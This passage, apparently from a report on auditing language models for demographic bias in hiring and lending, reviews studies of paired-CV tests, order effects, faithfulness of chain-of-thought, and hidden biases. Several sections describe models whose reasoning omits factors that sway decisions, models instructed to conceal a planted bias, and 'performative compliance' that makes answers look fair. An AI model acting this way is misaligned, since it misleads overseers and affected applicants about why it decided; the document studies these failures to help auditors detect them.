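The measured bias can be much larger when a model compares candidates directly, as recruiters often do. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and the other with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. Over 30,690 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the man 43.1%, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. The preference appeared in every model and every profession, although the result for carpenters was not statistically significant.

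When the same models scored the CVs one at a time, women's average scores were negligibly higher, and no individual model showed a significant difference. Rozado also replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". The models slightly preferred A, but the gender gap disappeared once each label stood for men and women equally often. This is good evidence that the names caused the gap.

List order had an even larger effect. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, 27 points more than the second. Order can't have created the preference for women, because swapping the names put the woman first once and second once. But it may have hidden part of the preference, since a model that picks the first candidate both times adds one woman and one man to the count.

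*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) extended the method to 20 models and to decisions such as promotions, mortgages and evictions. When being selected helped the person, the models chose women 56.4% of the time and the first-listed person 57.2% of the time. When it hurt the person, as with a layoff, they chose women 48.7% of the time, and the effect of order was weak or absent. Differences between ethnic groups were extremely small.

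Order also matters in other tests, but their results differ on how its effect compares with those of gender and race. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that order effects were mostly stronger than gender effects, and that models choosing among three options tended to prefer the middle one. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), coming first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the difference could have been due to chance. An auditor should show every pair in both orders or include list position as a factor in the regression. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) takes the second approach, estimating how much ratings, prices and position each change a hotel's chance of selection. An employer should probably disclose a large order effect too, even though no law protects people listed second.

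### Common errors

In the US, a first name that is common among Black families may also suggest an applicant's age, region or parents' income, so a model that responds to social class can appear to respond to race. *Fragile Preferences* found that models also favor particular names. The pain-management audit used two names per group to separate those preferences from a group effect, which is better than one but still very few. Rozado's hiring experiment drew on 110 first names for each sex. A long list averages out preferences for particular names, but it doesn't remove a class difference between the groups' names. To remove that difference, the tester has to match the names on class or state each applicant's background in the file.

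Stating the race outright avoids the problem with names but makes the test less realistic. Few real loan files describe the applicant as "a young Black woman", and a model may recognise that such a file is a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, models asked to describe the task in their own words called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, even when the attribute that varied was irrelevant.

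Editing a file can affect a model's decision in ways unrelated to the attribute. *FAIRE* (2025) compared original résumés with versions edited to suggest a man or a woman. For human-resources jobs, GPT-4o-mini scored the female versions 0.34 points below the originals and the male versions 0.52 points below. The drop for the female versions alone could be mistaken for bias against women. The two edited versions should be compared with each other, because the editing itself may lower the score. Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for the editing more closely by giving every version a descriptive line with the same grammar and number of words. They also included control versions with a meaningless attribute or a rare word, to show how much any small change to the text affects the model.

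Testing many attributes or models will turn up some apparent biases by chance. If a tester checks 20 attributes that have no effect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Correction matters most when software searches for unsuspected factors, since it may test a great many. Arcuschin and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, and their result for religion in the loan test would remain significant after correction for more than 50,000 tests.

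In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate applicants for credit, jobs and rented housing while varying five attributes. He didn't correct the 270 resulting tests for multiple comparisons. By chance alone, about 14 would be significant at the 5% level, but 154 were. Most of those effects must be real, but a reader can't tell which ones aren't, so a bank shouldn't rely on a single significant result for the model it uses.

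Chupilkin's ratings also show how an experiment can differ from real use. On a scale from 0 to 100, Black applicants for credit scored 0.94 points higher than White applicants with the same finances. How many loans that would change depends on the lender's cut-off and how many applicants are close to it. In the hiring task, the average rating was 94.7, which left little room for any attribute to raise it. Rozado's CVs were unrealistic because language models wrote them and the two candidates in each pair were about equally qualified. A preference that decides between nearly equal candidates may rarely matter when one is clearly better, although final shortlists often consist of similar people.

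### Why studies disagree about direction

Many recent experiments find that models favour women and people from ethnic minorities. Rozado's and Havinga's results on gender fit this pattern, and Chupilkin found higher average ratings for women and for Black applicants in all three of his settings. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a study that changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. The models rated women and people of colour above White men.

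Some clear results go in the other direction. Hoffmann and colleagues found a penalty for women's names in web writing. Earlier studies that Chupilkin cites found that Black-associated names did worse when software retrieved résumés from a large collection, and that Black men received lower scores when models rated résumés. In Chupilkin's own experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 gave Black applicants lower credit ratings than White ones, contrary to the average result across the 18 models. In *FAIRE*, GPT-4o scored men's names slightly higher for IT jobs and women's names very slightly higher for human resources.

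Some of this disagreement probably comes from testing different models on different jobs, and some from the form of the cue. Chupilkin cites research in which models described Black people favourably when race was explicit but judged speakers of African American English more harshly. If a bank's model behaves like that, adding the word "Black" to each file could reveal a preference for Black applicants, while rewriting their personal statements in dialect could reveal a penalty. Real applications are more likely to contain the dialect than the word "Black", so the bank needs to test with the cues its applicants provide.

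## Comparing the reasons a model gives with the factors that move it

Once a bank has measured a factor's effect, it can count how often the model cited that factor in its reasoning on the discordant pairs. If the count is high, someone who reads the explanations has a fair chance of noticing the bias, but if it is close to zero, only a paired test will reveal it. Researchers first made this comparison with influences they had planted themselves, so that they would know what had changed the answer.

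### Planted hints

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) lists the hints that researchers have tried. Some openly suggest an answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. Others are closer to leaks, such as a metadata tag that contains the answer, or black squares that mark the correct option in worked examples.

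Turpin and colleagues (2023) used such hints in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and argued that written reasoning is systematically unfaithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They considered the reasoning useful for monitoring but too unreliable to depend on alone. Chua and Evans (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* According to Arcuschin and colleagues' summary, the reasoning models acknowledged the planted cues far more often than ordinary models (59% of cases against 7%), but still left them out about two times in five.

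When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on three small models, the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the switched answers, and nearly every time when the hint was the metadata or the black squares. In two larger models, the lowest omission rate was about 65%.

A bank can't conclude much about religion from these tests, because a planted hint is blatant and irrelevant to the question, whereas an applicant's religion is an ordinary part of the file. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test is also becoming less useful, because newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer switched answers to examine. The paper quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admits that it has no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful.

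### Looking for factors nobody planted

The loan test on religion came from a method that needs no planted hint. Arcuschin and colleagues wanted to find unverbalized biases, meaning biases that measurably move a model's decisions but that it rarely cites in its reasoning. Their software works through these steps:

1. It sorts the files into ten groups of similar content and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads those 30 files and lists attributes that a biased person might use. It never sees the tested model's decisions.
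2. A second model writes two versions of each file, one with more of the attribute and one with less. A third model checks a sample of these pairs and discards the attribute if more than a quarter of them changed something else that could matter.
3. The tested model decides the original files. If its reasoning cites an attribute in more than 30% of them, the software drops that attribute, because the model already discusses it openly.
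4. The tested model decides 200 pairs, and the number grows at each later stage. Another model reads the reasoning on the discordant pairs and judges whether it cites the attribute. If more than 30% of that reasoning does, the software drops the attribute.
5. McNemar's test decides whether the remaining attributes have an effect. The threshold is very strict at first and relaxes as pairs accumulate. The software gives up on an attribute once its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%.

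The reasoning counts as citing an attribute only if it uses the attribute as a justification. Repeating that the applicant is Hindu is not enough. The software examines only discordant pairs, in which the two decisions differ, because a pair with identical decisions gives no evidence that the attribute affected the outcome.

The quality check in step 2 removed 235 of 556 candidate attributes, which shows how hard it is to change one thing at a time. For example, to test for a preference for elite schools, the software often replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, which changes the level of the degree as well as the prestige of the school.

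Arcuschin and colleagues ran the method on seven models, using 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They found 52 unverbalized biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and an average of 3.4. Many of the 52 are duplicates. GPT-4.1's six in hiring, for instance, are three versions of a preference for women and three of a preference for Black candidates. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but say they have no direct evidence for this.

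Ethnicity had the largest effect in lending. One application came from a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him when the application described him as Caucasian, calling the income exceptionally high for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. Across 1,490 pairs, minority ethnicity raised the approval rate by 6.0 percentage points, and the reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the responses where the decision flipped.

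Whether a model cites a factor can depend on the task. When Gemma 3 12B decided loan applications, better English raised approvals by 3.5 points, but the reasoning cited it in only 1.0% of the cases where the decision flipped. In a hiring test, the effect of better English was 21.5 points, and the reasoning cited it 79% of the time. Finding that a model cites a factor in one task therefore doesn't show that it will in another.

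The reported effect sizes are less certain than they look. Arcuschin and colleagues describe them as lower bounds because strict statistical thresholds suppress borderline findings. But those thresholds probably caused the study both to miss some biases and to overestimate the ones it found. At the usual sample sizes, the method could reliably detect only effects of at least 4 or 5 points, so a true effect of 2 or 3 points would mostly pass the test when chance had inflated it. A bank that finds a bias this way should measure it again on fresh applications before publishing a number.

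A third of the reported confidence intervals include zero, although all 52 effects passed a strict significance test. This is probably because the formula for the intervals is meant for two separate groups of applicants and ignores the pairing. The interval for the religion effect runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, much wider than the 2 to 5 points that the p-value implies.

### How far to trust a low citation rate

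Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B through its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's input. Each planted instruction told the model to favour or penalise some attribute. Half also told it to hide this from its reasoning, and the rest told it to be open about it. The software found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%), always identifying their direction correctly, and flagged none of the 40 open ones as hidden. In the six misses, it detected an effect but misclassified the reasoning as citing the attribute.

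The 85% is an optimistic estimate of the share of real biases the method would find. The secret instructions told the model always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other, which should produce a far larger effect than 3 or 4 points. The researchers also chose the attributes from those their software had already proposed, so the check doesn't test the software's ability to propose them. Repeated runs show better what a single search can miss. In five runs on the same loan task, the software found a gender bias every time but a preference for ethnic-minority applicants only twice.

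The model that judges citations makes mistakes too. Two of the researchers labelled 100 samples by hand, and the judge matched their consensus on 84. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67 between the judge and the humans and 0.74 between the two humans. People also disagree fairly often about whether a piece of reasoning cites a factor. Most of the judge's errors were marking a factor as cited when it wasn't, which would make the software miss unverbalized biases rather than report ones that don't exist.

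Random flips are a more serious complication, because reasoning that doesn't mention religion is not incomplete if the decision flipped by chance. The published size and p-value of the religion effect imply about 350 discordant pairs, with around 90 more in one direction than in the other. Religion may therefore explain only about a quarter of the flips. A model that cited religion exactly when it tipped the decision might cite it in only 26% of the discordant pairs, which is below the 30% threshold.

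The actual rate was 12.4%, so the reasoning probably left religion out too often, but by less than the raw figure suggests. The result for ethnicity is much stronger. The same calculation gives about 150 discordant pairs, and ethnicity must explain at least 60% of them, but the reasoning cited it in only 1.7% of the flipped responses.

The choice of 30% makes little difference to the research findings, because most factors have citation rates well above or below it. Only about 8% of the factors that the researchers checked on discordant pairs had rates between 20% and 40%. But 30% would be a bad threshold for a bank, because the software treats a factor cited in 35% of flipped decisions as openly discussed, although 65% of the explanations leave it out. A disclosure should give the citation rate and the number of discordant pairs in each direction.

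### When a model mentions more

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more than the other models did. In the university task, it mentioned race in 67.5% of its reasoning on unaltered applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. It often inferred an applicant's race from a name and wrote that admitting the applicant "adds diversity value". In the loan task, it also mentioned demographics but described them as irrelevant to the decision.

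Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok the most transparent of the seven models and say that it still has underlying biases. Their evidence supports only part of this. Grok showed three of the unverbalized biases found in other models: two versions of a preference for Black-associated names in hiring, and a 2.1-point preference for women in lending. The software did not report the other models' remaining 27 biases for Grok. It dropped ten because Grok mentioned the factor, and it found no significant effect for the other 17. The software also never ran a paired test on a factor that Grok's ordinary reasoning cited too often. Grok may well have had the same biases as the other models and mentioned them, but this experiment can't establish how many.

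The loan remarks are hard to classify. Arcuschin and colleagues define citing a factor to include dismissing it as irrelevant, yet in their limitations they treat Grok's dismissals as false alarms. For a bank, dismissals should be a separate category. If heritage does shift the decisions, an explanation that calls it irrelevant is false, which is worse than not mentioning it.

A simple instruction can also stop a model from mentioning a factor that affects its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a radical Republican. Its agreement with the statements rose by 32 percentage points, and it mentioned the assigned identity in 48% of its reasoning. When they also told it to hide the identity, the mentions fell to zero and the shift was 39 points. A lender who instructs a model not to discuss protected characteristics could accidentally hide a bias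 in the same way without removing it.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't clearly solve this either. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models built from the same base, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chatbot. For loan decisions, the software found that QwQ's reasoning cited 96 of its 99 significant factors and the ordinary model's cited 104 of 107, which is 97% in both cases. The three remaining factors for each model were unverbalized biases. Both models favoured minority applicants, but only QwQ favoured women and only the ordinary model favoured a formal tone.

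This does not necessarily contradict the 59% and 7% that Chua and Evans reported, because the percentages measure different things. Chua and Evans counted how often models acknowledged a cue. The 97% is the share of factors that passed a 30% threshold, and many of those factors were probably ones like income and credit score, which any loan model would discuss. QwQ could cite religion twice as often as its counterpart without changing that figure. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that models find an explicit cue easier to recognise and report than a learned bias. That is plausible, but one pair of models on one task is weak evidence for it.

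### Biased answers without biased reasoning

A model's written reasoning can also contain prejudice. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that give biased answers also write biased reasoning. They used BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 questions about social groups. Many of the questions lack the information needed to answer them. For example, two people of different races go to a restaurant, the restaurant blows up, and the model has to choose who did it or answer that it can't tell.

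Across five models, the correlation between bias in the answers and bias in the reasoning was mostly below 0.6. So a model can give a stereotyped answer after reasoning that looks fair, and a reviewer who screens the reasoning for offensive generalisations will miss some of the biased decisions. The true correlation may be higher, because Rajwal and colleagues used another language model, Llama 3 70B, to decide which reasoning was biased, and errors in those labels would lower the measured correlation. The researchers also assume that people, unlike the models, have biased thoughts when they make biased decisions. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking and job-candidate experiments are a good reason to doubt that people are so different.

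In another experiment, Rajwal and colleagues put reasoning into the prompt before the model answered. Unbiased reasoning made all five models' answers less biased, and biased reasoning made them more biased. The reasoning therefore influences the answer, even though its tone is a poor guide to whether the answer is biased.

### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava make the main objection to citation tests, which is that the tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's calculation involves a huge number of small influences, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. Reasoning might omit a hint that influenced the answer and still describe the rest of the process accurately.

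Other checks tested whether reasoning that had failed the citation test still affected the answer. One replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. The share of reasoning that passed this check varied widely across models and hints, exceeding 20% in many settings and reaching 60% in one. Another check retrained the model to forget one step of its reasoning, then asked for the answer without any reasoning. For one small Llama model, at least half of the reasoning that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

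They then split the effect of a hint into the part that acts directly on the answer and the part that passes through the reasoning. P is the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(with hint, original reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, reasoning written under the hint) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

The indirect effect is measured by pasting the hinted reasoning into a question that has no hint. With the professor's hint, the effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though Zaman and Srivastava had selected reasoning that did not mention the professor. Such reasoning therefore influences the model's answer and does not only justify one it has already chosen.

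A bank could run the same experiment on the religion pair. It would paste the reasoning from the approved version into the file that lacks the sentence about a minority religion, then check whether approval became more likely. If it did, part of religion's effect on the decision would be passing through the paragraph about the debt ratio. By Zaman and Srivastava's standard, that would count in favour of the reasoning. But it would hardly reassure the bank, because the bias would be affecting the decision through what looks like ordinary financial reasoning.

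For their remaining argument, they generated 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, that chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at 16 attempts but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, which more attempts can repair.

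A model can reach about 90% even if it seldom mentions the hint. If it mentions the hint in 13% of its answers, the chance that at least one of 16 answers mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that extra attempts hardly helped with the metadata and the black squares, so repetition doesn't automatically produce a mention. But extra attempts would also hardly help if the mention rate for those two were very close to zero.

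Repetition may still be useful to an auditor, who can generate many explanations for one file and collect every factor they cite. If the chance of citing religion were the same for every flipped decision, at least one of 16 explanations would cite it about 88% of the time. For ethnicity in the same model, the figure would be only about 24%. An applicant normally gets one explanation, so repetition would not help them learn why the bank refused a loan.

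Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge a weakness in their evidence. When their judge labelled reasoning as mentioning the hint, it was right only 36% of the time. It also missed 69% of the real mentions, so some of the reasoning they treated as not mentioning the hint must have mentioned it. Their conclusions held when they repeated the checks with dots and forgotten steps on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

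A model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that its reasoning is unfaithful. This doesn't show that all reasoning is faithful, but it is a fair objection to dismissing a model's reasoning entirely because of the omission. It is much less reassuring for a bank, because a disclosure has to name the factor. If the reasoning omits religion, an applicant can't learn from it that religion mattered, whether the cause is compression or something worse.

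### Testing explanations by prediction

One might also judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next, a property called simulatability. Mayne and colleagues gave a model a short profile, such as a patient's, and asked for a decision and an explanation. They then chose a real profile from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two details. A second model, the predictor, guessed what the first model would decide in the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.

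If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀)

The score is the gain in accuracy from the explanation, divided by the largest possible gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 10/30, or one third.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than ones written by other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information that another model's plausible account lacks.

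Some explanations were badly misleading. In Mayne and colleagues' study, all five predictors read the explanation and still guessed wrong about 15% of the time for the smallest model and between about 6% and 9% of the time for the leading commercial ones, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. Some of these errors come from inconsistent models, because a decision that varies from run to run is hard to predict reliably. But in the two models where they measured this inconsistency, it accounted for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

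One of GPT-5.2's misleading explanations closely resembles the loan case. A self-driving car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. It spared the women both times, but someone who believed its stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

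Protected characteristics did not generally cause this kind of failure. In the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when a person's education or occupation changed, while changes of sex, race or age did not affect the risk. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mostly struggle to put complicated judgements into words, and are not hiding social bias. They may be right, but the result doesn't show that the explanations include sex or race, because if changing someone's race rarely changes the decision, someone predicting it without knowing the effect of race will rarely be wrong.

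### How explanations can help and still hide a bias

The same thing would happen with loans. Suppose a tester asks a predictor 1,000 questions. In 950 of them the new application differs in its finances, and in 50 only in religion. Explanations about debt and income might help the predictor get 100 more of the financial questions right. In the invented example with the same effect size as the real loan test, the decision flipped in 14% of the religion pairs, or 7 of the 50 here. If the explanations never cite religion, the predictor will miss those seven. The misses lower its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, while the extra correct answers on the financial questions raise it by 10.

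An honest explanation would not recover even those seven. Suppose the model wrote that a minority religion raises the chance of approval by 3.7 points. For almost any single applicant, the best guess would still be that changing the religion would not change the decision. The information is accurate and a regulator would want it, but it doesn't improve the predictions. A test that scores one decision at a time therefore barely rewards a model for revealing a small bias and barely penalises it for leaving one out.

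Mayne and colleagues say their score is an average that may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. It also varies by subject, from 43% on the diabetes data to 6% on the moral dilemmas. So even if a vendor truthfully claims that its model's explanations are faithful on average, a bank can't infer that they are faithful about religion. The bank should ask for the measured effect of religion and for the share of explanations on the flipped pairs that cite religion as a reason, dismiss it or leave it out.

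## Finding bias that fair-looking answers hide

If a bank replaces "Christian" with "Hindu" in 2,500 applications and the approval rate doesn't change, it has good evidence that the word makes little difference. But a surname or a year of volunteering at a temple might still affect approvals.

Training could make a model's answers look fair without removing its bias. If a developer rewards a model for fair answers to questions that state a person's race, sex or religion outright, the model can earn the reward by answering carefully whenever such a word appears, without changing what it infers about people from the rest of the text. It would then pass any test that uses the same words. *Moral Safety in LLMs* calls this "performative compliance".

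### Conveying the attribute indirectly

A bank can look for this by measuring the same bias twice, once with a label and once with a hint:

1. Write four versions of each file. Two state the applicant's religion directly, as Hindu or Christian. The other two convey it through something that appears in the bank's real files, such as a surname or a charity.
2. In a separate conversation, ask the model which religion the applicant probably has. Drop any hint it doesn't recognise, because a hint the model misses can't reveal a bias.
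3. Calculate the effect size for the direct versions and for the indirect ones, then subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat the test with an equally unusual detail that has nothing to do with religion, to see how much any added detail affects the decisions.

The comparison needs a lot of data. In the invented loan example, the effect had a standard error of 0.75 points. The difference between two such effects has a standard error of about 1.1 points (0.75 × √2), so with 2,500 files the bank has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points.

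*Moral Safety in LLMs* applies a version of this test to 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options. Human raters had marked which option was better for the person described. Each model first chose without demographic information, then chose again for each of four people, whose gender and race the prompt either stated or hid in a logic puzzle. The puzzle had only one solution and gave clues such as "A and B have the same gender" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian".

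Among dilemmas that a model had first decided in the person's favour, the researchers counted how often it switched against them, and among the rest, how often it switched in their favour. Across 13 models, the rate of harmful switches was 4.4 points higher with the puzzle than with the label, while the rate of favourable switches was only 0.9 points higher. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, since the models almost never got the puzzle wrong.

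The net effect, which is the favourable rate minus the harmful one, fell for every group:

| Group | Label stated | Identity in a puzzle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +0.5 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Women | +2.8 | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| Non-binary people | +3.1 | −0.5 | −3.6 |
| Asian | +3.9 | +0.3 | −3.6 |
| White | +2.8 | −0.1 | −2.9 |
| Muslim | +2.2 | −0.9 | −3.1 |
| Black | +1.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| Hispanic | −0.1 | −5.1 | −5.0 |

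This is much weaker evidence of hidden discrimination than the 4.4-point figure suggests. Men and White people lost about as much as most other groups, so most differences between groups hardly changed. Women's advantage over men shrank from 2.3 points to 1.8. Only Hispanic people fell clearly further behind. The models seem to have treated everybody a little worse when a puzzle replaced the labels, which is odd but not obviously prejudice.

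The extra work of solving the puzzle may itself cause the shift. To check, the researchers gave six models equally hard puzzles about people's favourite numbers and letters, using first names to convey gender and race. In three small models, this control reproduced 85% to 100% of the original shift, so the extra work probably explains most of it. The control reproduced only 19% in DeepSeek V3.2 and 33% in Gemini 3 Flash. In Grok 4.1 Fast, the shift went the other way.

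*Moral Safety in LLMs* attributes the remainder in DeepSeek and Gemini to the missing label, but the control had no label either. If removing the label were enough to make these models treat people worse, the names should have produced most of the shift too, unless the models treat a name almost like a label. So the experiment doesn't show that these two models would treat applicants worse when a surname replaces a stated race.

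Another check casts doubt on the size of the effect. When the researchers rearranged which of the four people had which identity, the average net effect on the same dilemmas went from −2.3 to +1.1 points. Grok accounts for much of that change, and each model received at most 50 dilemmas per arrangement, so some of it is noise. The change is still about as large as the shift the researchers set out to explain.

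A bank should therefore make the same comparison using hints from its own files instead of puzzles, because they are more realistic. However, a test with surnames can't show by itself that the model was responding to religion rather than to class or region.

### Counting the cases a model won't judge

A test can also miss a bias because it discards some of the answers. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) studied how models treat information from people described in different ways. They stated the descriptions directly, so the study isn't a test of hints, but it shows how a model can look fair when a test counts only the cases where it gives a judgment.

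The experiment used a game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model had to work out which urn the chips came from. It was shown one chip, and another participant reported the colour of a second. These reports were true 80% of the time, but the model was not told this. It had to rate the participant's reliability from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 means the report is worthless, because it is as likely to be false as true.

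Only the participant's description varied, for example "a Black male professor" or "another participant, who is left-handed". Each of the 22 descriptions appeared in 30 sessions for each of ten combinations of model and settings, for a total of 6,600 sessions.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, showed the widest gap. It answered exactly 0.5 for 46% of the participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it did assess them, it trusted Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. If d is the average trust among assessed participants and π is the share that the model declines to assess, then

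overall trust = d − π(d − 0.5)

This gives 0.85 − 0.46 × 0.35 = 0.69 for Black participants and 0.81 − 0.09 × 0.31 = 0.78 for white participants. An auditor who excluded the non-assessments would report a small preference for Black participants (0.85 against 0.81), although their information counted for less overall. Averages can also hide the problem. The model declined to assess 27% of Black male professors and 10% of white male professors, but its average trust in both groups was 0.77.

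Treating 0.5 as the sensible answer about a stranger doesn't explain why the rate of 0.5 answers depended on race. Answers between 0.5 and 0.6 were also very rare, which suggests that the models were making a separate decision to disregard the report, not just expressing strong doubt.

The other models didn't all behave like Luna. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its low reasoning setting, disregarded white participants more often than Black ones (47% compared with 35%). Claude Opus 5 assessed everyone and trusted Black participants slightly more. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 66% of Black participants and 41% of white ones. A bank therefore can't assume either way whether its own model has Luna's pattern.

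Arnold and colleagues also argue that models protect particular words rather than the groups they describe. When models declined to assess someone described in English as Black, 65% of their explanations mentioned that identity. In Spanish, 70% of the explanations mentioned it for "afrodescendiente" and none did for "negro". These percentages measure only what the models wrote, and the explanations are a poor guide to which descriptions affect the decision, as they were in the loan test. Luna, for example, declined to assess 67% of participants described as Indigenous but mentioned that identity in only 3% of its explanations for doing so.

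Telling a model to ignore a possible source of bias can make its answers worse. When Arnold and colleagues told the model to treat the description as irrelevant, it disregarded 63% to 93% of the reports from each group, including participants who had no description.

In lending, the equivalent of 0.5 is an answer like "insufficient information" or "refer to a human". The bank should count these answers as a separate outcome and report their rate for each group. It should also calculate the effect size over all applications, including those the model didn't decide. Otherwise the bank could miss the bias of a model that approves Hindu and Christian applicants equally often when it decides, but sends far more of the Hindu applicants to slow manual review.

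### Looking for an estimate of competence inside the model

Both of those tests use only what a model writes. Someone with access to the model's internals can also examine its activations, the numbers the network calculates as it processes text. Each layer produces a long list of them for every word fragment. A representation is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to something, such as the language of the text or the writer's expertise.

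Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a representation of expertise in three small open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and Meta's Llama 3 8B. They ran the models on sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and on others like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Subtracting the average activations for the beginners from those for the experts gives a list of numbers, e, that points from "novice" towards "expert". For any new text with activations h, the expertise score is

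E = (h · e)/‖e‖

This measures how far the activations lie in the expert direction. A high score alone proves little, because e might capture something else that differs between the two sets of sentences, such as confidence. To find out whether the model uses it, the researchers made a causal intervention. They added a multiple of e to the activations while the model was working:

new h = h + αe

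A list of numbers used this way is called a steering vector. The models answered work-related questions in more complex language when α was positive and in simpler language when it was negative. So the vector affects behaviour roughly as an estimate of the user's expertise should.

The researchers then added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to 2,000 questions from 20 occupations. Race and income changed the expertise score in some models, though not always in the direction a stereotype would predict. Gemma 2 9B gave higher scores to users who said they were Black, Hispanic or on a low income. Income affected the complexity of the answers, but race and gender had little effect on it. A test based on the answers alone would have missed most of the differences in the scores.

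Fuentes and Mueller also steered the models while they decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job. There were 111 résumés, each with names that suggested different races and genders. The share of applicants hired was:

| Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

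These large effects show that the vector can change hiring decisions, but not that it makes them biased. Without steering, hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender. The main text states that the internal signals differed between groups in this task, but the appendix reports no significant differences in the scores either. For Gemma 2 9B, the average scores for the four groups were all between 67.0 and 67.3.

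A demographic remark changed the internal score in one task, and an artificial push along the same vector changed who got hired in another. But no experiment showed that a name on a résumé changes the score enough to change a hiring decision, and the artificial push may be far bigger than any change a name produces. The vector also may not be specific to expertise. It closely resembled vectors for other workplace qualities, and in Llama 3 8B the rejected candidates often had the higher expertise scores.

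*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. It found that a chain of thought made models divide their attention more evenly between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words, but that gender bias was still present in the activations. The evidence for this bias came from probes, small networks trained to read information from another model's activations, which predicted whether the model was about to give a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped one or neither. However, activations that lead to an answer should contain information about that answer, so a successful probe doesn't reveal a bias that the model's behaviour hides.

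A bank that reaches its model over the internet usually has no access to the activations, so it can't run any of these tests and would have to ask the developer.

### Having another model describe the activations

A model's activations are thousands of numbers that are difficult to read, so researchers have built tools that put them into words. They copy the activations of the model under study into a second model, the verbalizer, and ask it a question such as "Does this person seem reliable?" The answer can help reveal an unspoken bias, but it may also reflect the verbalizer's own associations, because the verbalizer is a language model too.

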